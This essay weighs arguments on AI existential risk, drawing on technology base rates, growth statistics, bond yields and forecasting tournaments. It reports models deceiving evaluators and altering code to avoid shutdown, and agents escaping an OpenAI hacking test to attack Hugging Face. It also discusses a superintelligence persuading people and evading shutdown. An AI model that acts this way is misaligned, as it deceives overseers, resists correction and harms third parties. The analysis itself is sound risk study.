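*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out why advanced AI might differ from earlier inventions. An AI agent can choose and carry out a long series of actions, whereas a plough does nothing until a farmer uses it. People may also find it hard to specify what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. A capable system with a badly specified goal might resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining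 resources would help it achieve almost any goal.

Researchers have seen early signs of such behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* reports that models in experiments have deceived evaluators and changed code to avoid shutdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has described AI systems that seemed to lie to users against their instructions, according to Prospect. Electric motors do nothing comparable, though these examples don't show that an AI system has a lasting goal of its own.

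Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI agents are becoming more independent. In a May 2026 post on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built a computer operating system for about $900 from a single prompt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code. But they still saw the project as further evidence that agents can do certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

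AI might also improve its own successors. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation builds a more capable one. Earlier inventions sped up research too, but people still had to do most of the thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that progress would run into limits outside the machine. This is convincing where progress depends on drug trials or new laws, but less so for hacking or research that needs only computers.

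Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. They consider the objection that people would have many opportunities to intervene first. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, says that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Others point out that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, or that people could switch it off.

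Swoboda and colleagues think the best opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds a superintelligence. Once built, it could persuade people to help it, earn money and anticipate attempts to shut it down. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, since a system that outperforms people at nearly everything would also outperform them at avoiding shutdown. The definition does not show that anyone can build such a system, or that there would be no warning signs from weaker systems first.

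The Institute for Security and Technology expects people to lose control gradually, which would give them time to notice and respond. But it warns that a system could mislead people while appearing normal most of the time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects do not make AI a normal technology. A slow start is reassuring only if people can still correct the problem once they notice it.

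Between May and late July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, and hundreds of them had broken out of the test environment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the incident as an AI civilisation and a conspiracy. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that such language treats software as human and distracts from OpenAI's inadequate safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, likewise argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the breach. The engineer Daniel Alabi, quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, faults OpenAI for assessing the agents only at the start, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds.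 These criticisms are compatible with Patel's reading, because poor engineering explains how the agents got out, and their independence explains why they then attacked another company. The breach is therefore good evidence that AI, unlike earlier tools, can act outside its authorised scope. It is weak evidence that a failure would be irreversible, since people discovered this one and responded. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face used another AI system to defend itself, which fits Mokyr's pattern. However, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company could not use models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had to rely on Chinese ones.

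### Is "technology" a useful class?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the argument from past technology rests on a "bucket error", treating several different things as one. Fire, ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses are all technology, but they share little that would help predict their effects. She notes that people who praise technological progress often leave out nuclear and chemical weapons. She argues that AI is a technology, but that calling it a weapon or, eventually, an "alien mind" would be just as accurate.

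One reader defended the broad class, arguing that more cases make an estimate more reliable. He compared the decision to choosing whether to have a bone marrow transplant that kills 66% of patients who would otherwise certainly die. In his view, they should accept the treatment even though they can't know whether they will survive it.

The transplant example better supports Elmore's argument. Doctors get the 66% from patients who had that treatment, and a base rate for all medical treatments, including aspirin and eye drops, would be dangerously misleading. The example also assumes that refusing treatment means certain death. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but humanity does not face extinction within a few years if it waits to build advanced AI.

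Another reader offered a more modest defence, arguing that "technological progress is good" is, like "lying is bad", a useful rule that enough evidence can override. This is a sensible way to use the record, and it puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI is an exception. But a technology can be good on average and still carry an unacceptable risk of extinction.

Pessimists can also misuse the past. Some argue that AI will create existential risk because rapid technological progress has done so before. One participant in an online discussion called this argument circular. Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century discoveries about electricity endangered humanity only if they helped lead to a dangerous technology such as AI, so someone who doubts that AI is dangerous has no reason to count them as an example.

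A defender replied that existential risk always concerns a possible future event, so the evidence has to come from how close humanity has come to danger. This works for nuclear weapons, because people could recognise their danger without having any opinion about AI, but it leaves a trend with very few cases that begins only in 1945. The optimists' argument can also be circular if it assumes that AI belongs with safe inventions and then uses their record to show that AI is safe.

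### How far specific evidence should change the estimate

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with specific evidence by multiplying the odds of a catastrophe by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if AI were going to cause a catastrophe than if it were not. The table applies two such ratios to three of the base rates above.

| Base rate | After evidence with a ratio of 2 | After evidence with a ratio of 20 |
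|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4% | 8% | 45% |
| 20% | 33% | 83% |

Weak evidence should hardly change a low estimate, so someone who starts at 0.1% can hear a worrying story about AI and reasonably remain calm. Strong evidence should change it much more, but the new estimate still depends on the starting one. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for any finding about AI, so that number is also a matter of judgement.

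People can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who uses the base rate for new species because AI acts on its own, and then multiplies the odds for the same reason, would exaggerate the danger. An optimist makes the same mistake by using the base rate for consumer inventions because people control AI, and then citing that control as further evidence of safety.

Specific evidence deserves the most weight when it concerns whatever made the earlier cases safe. The Boeing 737 had flown for half a century when the 737 MAX entered service in 2017. The MAX had new software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Two MAXs crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before regulators grounded the fleet. An engineer who had understood the fault before the crashes should have given little weight to the record of older 737s, which lacked the software.

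People operated earlier technologies, survived their failures and could correct them. There is now good evidence that AI agents can act without an operator choosing each step, but the evidence that AI will rapidly improve itself, or that its first serious failure will be impossible to correct, is still mostly theoretical. No known fault in advanced AI is as well understood as the one in the 737 MAX, and nobody can yet inspect a finished design.

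The good record of technology is a reason to ask for specific evidence before accepting a 50% chance of catastrophe. It cannot rule out a chance of 1% or 5%, because the base rate it implies ranges from 0.1% to 4%, depending on whether AI is grouped with technologies like refrigerators or with those like electricity. Someone with detailed evidence about whether people can keep control of advanced AI should rely mainly on that evidence.

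## Would growth figures, markets or forecasters give warning?

Someone who doubts that the good record of earlier technologies extends to advanced AI still has to decide when to worry. People have looked for warning in economic statistics, bond prices and the estimates of skilled forecasters.

### Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed seven signs that should appear before computers make the economy grow by more than 20% a year, its definition of a singularity. Whether this happens depends on how easily information can replace the other things that people buy and businesses use. If people spend a larger share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, the fast-improving part of the economy becomes more important and overall growth speeds up. But if computing can't replace food, land or nursing care, that share shrinks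 and growth comes to depend on whatever improves slowest.

The elasticity of substitution measures how spending responds as computing gets cheaper. If it is above 1, computing's share of spending grows, and if it is below 1, the share shrinks. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the elasticity is 1.25, information technology improves by 10% a year and the labour force stays constant. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years and wages soar, so his tests are designed to detect a boom rather than a disaster.

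| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data up to 2012–2014 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | They spent a slightly smaller share | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 and drifted down slightly | No |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Their share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
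| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | No |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | No |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8% to 6.4% between 1960 and 2012 | Yes |
| Wages rise ever faster | Yearly growth slowed from 2.0% in the 1990s to 1.1% | No |

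Nordhaus extrapolated the two signs that were present and concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income would take until about 2100 to reach the level associated with 20% growth, and information's share of capital would take more than a century to reach its corresponding level. Four of the six signs on the production side had moved in the wrong direction, and the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* treats this as evidence against the model itself.

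Even if the model were right, the tests would give little early warning. In another of Nordhaus's examples, computers make up 2% of consumer spending, their prices fall by 10% a year relative to other goods, and the elasticity is again 1.25. After ten years their share has risen to 2.6%, and total consumption is growing only 0.06 percentage points a year faster than before. Statisticians routinely revise growth figures by more than that, so an economy in the first decade of an explosion would look normal.

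The value of personal internet use missing from official figures is far too small to hide a boom, although some technologists argue that growth is already accelerating and the statistics miss it because so many digital services are free. Nordhaus valued the time Americans spent on personal internet use at about $135 billion in 2015. If that value had grown from nothing since 1995, official figures would have understated productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year.

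### Growth and AI ability in 2026

Nordhaus's data end before modern AI arrived, but growth has changed little since. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the economist Basil Halperin put American GDP growth at 2% to 3% a year. Output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, but no faster than during the computer boom around 2000.

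Jones has updated one of the tests. From 1985 to 2025, information technology's share of American GDP stayed between about 2% and about 3.2%. Computers spread everywhere, but their prices fell so fast that spending on them hardly rose as a share of the economy. Jones infers that the elasticity is below 1, which on Nordhaus's theory means that better computers alone will not cause an explosion. AI could still change this if it did work that computers have never been able to do.

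AI has improved much faster than the economy. The complexity of the tasks it can handle doubles within months, and Halperin mentions that the revenue of Anthropic, a leading developer, recently grew about tenfold in a year. Such growth can have little visible effect on GDP for a long time. If an AI company's sales rose from $1 billion to $10 billion, they would add at most about 0.03% to an economy of $30 trillion. A second tenfold rise would add 0.3%, and a third would add 3%, the largest single contribution to growth in living memory. If sales rose tenfold each year, economists watching only GDP would see almost nothing for the first two years.

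### Danger before growth

AI might become dangerous before it has much effect on the economy. Many large industries, such as health care, housing and transport, adopt new technology slowly, partly because of regulation. If the industries that could use AI freely made up a tenth of the economy and grew by 20% a year, while the rest grew by 2%, total growth would be 3.8%, about the rate America reached in the late 1990s.

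A dangerous use of AI may not need any of these industries. An AI-designed drug adds to GDP only after years of trials, but someone who used the same system to design a pathogen would not have to wait for trials. A developer could also keep its most capable system inside the company, where it would add little to measured output. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a serious breach but one far too small to affect national output.

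The economist Anton Korinek lists the likely symptoms of an AI take-off, in order, in a set of 2026 slides: rapid progress in other sciences, a fall in the value of mental work, self-replicating robots that make physical work cheaper too, and finally rapid economic growth. He and a colleague have proposed measuring the AI economy separately from the human one, which could reveal a change before it affects the total.

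Slow growth is weak evidence that AI is safe, and it is not evidence of danger. It offers some reassurance about a slow takeover that requires factories and robots, because AI that cannot yet run a warehouse or a hospital ward is unlikely to overpower humanity in that way. Developers also have a strong incentive to sell useful abilities early, so their revenue should rise before their systems become that dangerous. Slow growth is less reassuring about hacking or biological weapons, because an AI system could become very good at those while remaining poor at most jobs.

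### The interest-rate test

Long-term interest rates might reveal expectations that GDP cannot, because someone who lends money for 30 years needs a view about the next 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. In both cases people would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

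The basic rule is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, δ is the hazard rate, g is the growth rate of consumption and γ is the curvature of utility. The table takes ρ as 1% and γ as 1.

| Growth per year | Hazard rate per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% |
| 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 0 | 6% |
| 30% | 0 | 31% |

The second and third rows describe very different futures. Growth of 5% a year for 30 years would make people more than four times richer, while a hazard rate of 3% a year would give humanity only about a 40% chance of surviving that long. The interest rate is 6% in both cases, so a high rate could reflect either fast growth or existential risk.

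Other prices might give warning. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), if investors expected deadly AI, productive assets should become cheaper and things people can enjoy immediately should become more expensive. If they expected beneficial AI, the value of AI companies should rise. The stock market as a whole is harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that rapid growth would increase companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

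Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates directly, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also used forecasters' expectations of growth and inflation in 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher where and when expected growth was higher. These results support the growth part of the rule over the range of growth that countries have experienced. However, no country has expected to grow by 30% a year, and the comparisons cannot test how bond markets respond to the risk of human extinction.

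### What today's interest rates rule out

Chow and colleagues first published the argument in a 2023 forum post, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was unlikely for decades, unless markets were badly wrong. By March 2026 the 30-year rate had reached 2.75%. In a Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal range. He thinks rates have risen since the pandemic mainly because central banks were fighting inflation, and that borrowing to build data centres has probably added something. He considers rates this low to be evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but says it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected 5%.

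A moderate fear of extinction is just as hard to detect. Suppose investors expect 2% growth and no danger, so that the 30-year rate is 3%, as in the table's first row. If they came to believe that humanity had a 10% chance of dying out within 30 years, the rate would rise to only about 3.35%. A 10% chance that growth would jump to 30% for the last ten years of the period would raise it by almost exactly the same amount. Either increase would be about a tenth the size of the rise in long-term rates since the pandemic. Ordinary interest rates therefore show that investors are not confident of a boom or a catastrophe, but investors could still see a chance of either that most people would consider large.

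The rule also leaves out uncertainty. People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or cost them their jobs may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. When the rule includes this effect, the rate falls by γ²/2 times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the rate by 2 points, enough to offset the effect of a 2% hazard rate.

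*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, and Chow and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. If growth brings entirely new goods, such as treatments for ageing, rich people may still want extra money as much as ever, so the prospect of growth gives them no reason to stop saving. The same is true if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases, the fear of extinction would still raise rates, so a high rate would be a clearer sign of danger. But nobody knows how far either assumption is true.

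*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls close to zero. This can happen if most of the gains go to shareholders, while holders of safe bonds depend on wages and fear losing them. The bondholders save more because they expect to be poorer, which pushes the rate down.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined the yields of US government bonds (the yearly return that buyers get at the current price) before and after 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the interest-rate rule, yields should rise after evidence of faster progress. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before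 the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The site's forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. The falls within 15 trading days of a release were unlikely to be luck, but the evidence over longer periods was weaker. With so few releases, removing a particular two or three could also make the result statistically insignificant.

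Andrews and Farboodi applied the standard theory to these falls. The theory implies that investors who saw a new model came to expect slower growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters), or both. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that yearly chance would add up to almost 3 points. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers may seem surprisingly large. It would also be odd if people felt safer from extinction each time AI advanced faster than expected.

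They tested part of this explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones. Both would be worthless to their owners after extinction, so a change in the chance of extinction should affect their prices in the same proportion. But the price of ordinary long-term bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones around the releases. Changing fears of extinction could therefore be part of the explanation, but not all of it.

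Several rival explanations don't require investors to expect slower growth. Good news about AI may make rich people richer, and they save much of what they gain. Kung and Paron also question the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In related work, Kung argues that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, though Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against an American default. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell after releases of models that companies keep under their own control but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

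The bond evidence suggests that investors take AI's effect on the whole economy seriously, but it does not show whether they expect that effect to be good or bad. An official using bond yields as a warning of existential risk would not know whether to watch for a rise or a fall.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events, and 80 experts, many of whom specialised in AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk. They made forecasts alone, then debated in teams, and could win prizes for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Clancy used the tournament's estimates of the danger from engineered pandemics.

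The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that the human population will fall below 5,000 by 2100. The medians for separate causes do not add up to the median for all causes combined.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar natural events | 0.004% | 0.004% |
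| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters and experts agreed about natural events, for which fossils and craters provide a long record. They disagreed by a factor of about seven or eight on nuclear war and AI, and by a factor of 100 on engineered pathogens, none of which has a comparable record. They were closer on disasters that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at 9% and experts at 20%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a disaster would go on to kill almost everyone.

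Many superforecasters began from the fact that nothing has come close to wiping out humanity, and asked how anything could reach people in every remote part of the world. Many experts gave more weight to specific ways new technology might cause human extinction. Months of debate barely narrowed their disagreement. The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers studying it. The superforecasters' weakness was that they had proven their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two and usually have many precedents.

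### Why the worried and the unworried disagree

In a 2023 study published in 2024, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The participants spent about two months reading, talking to experts and answering one another's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

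The two groups made fairly similar forecasts for the next few years, and misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. The organisers looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The most useful question was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even an answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

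The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next 1,000 years and included other very bad outcomes from AI, such as the death of more than half of humanity. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Many sceptics accepted that AI might eventually be disastrous but doubted that it would happen this century. They expected society to change slowly, as it usually has, and demanded strong evidence for an event with no precedent. The worried group thought forecasts should start from the arrival of something more capable than people rather than from the history of ordinary inventions. The dispute is largely about base rates and which reference class to use, which helps explain why two months of discussion about AI itself changed so few minds.

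### How the forecasts have fared

The institute scored the tournament's first short-term questions in 2025 and found that AI had improved faster than both superforecasters and experts expected. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given about a 10% chance to the results that occurred, and experts about 25%. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the median expert had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

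Across all subjects, however, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did poorly. The scores are a good reason to distrust any low estimate of AI risk that depends on slow progress. They matter less for a low estimate that depends on extinction being hard to cause, because progress on mathematics tests is not evidence of how hard that would be.

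The extinction forecasts will be almost impossible to score. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100, and experts gave it 94%. If humanity does survive, an observer who started with no preference between the two groups should favour the superforecasters by only 1.05 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Forecasts are more useful as warnings when they concern something people can observe in advance. In another study from 2025, the institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated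 that an OpenAI model already had. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk back to about 0.4%.
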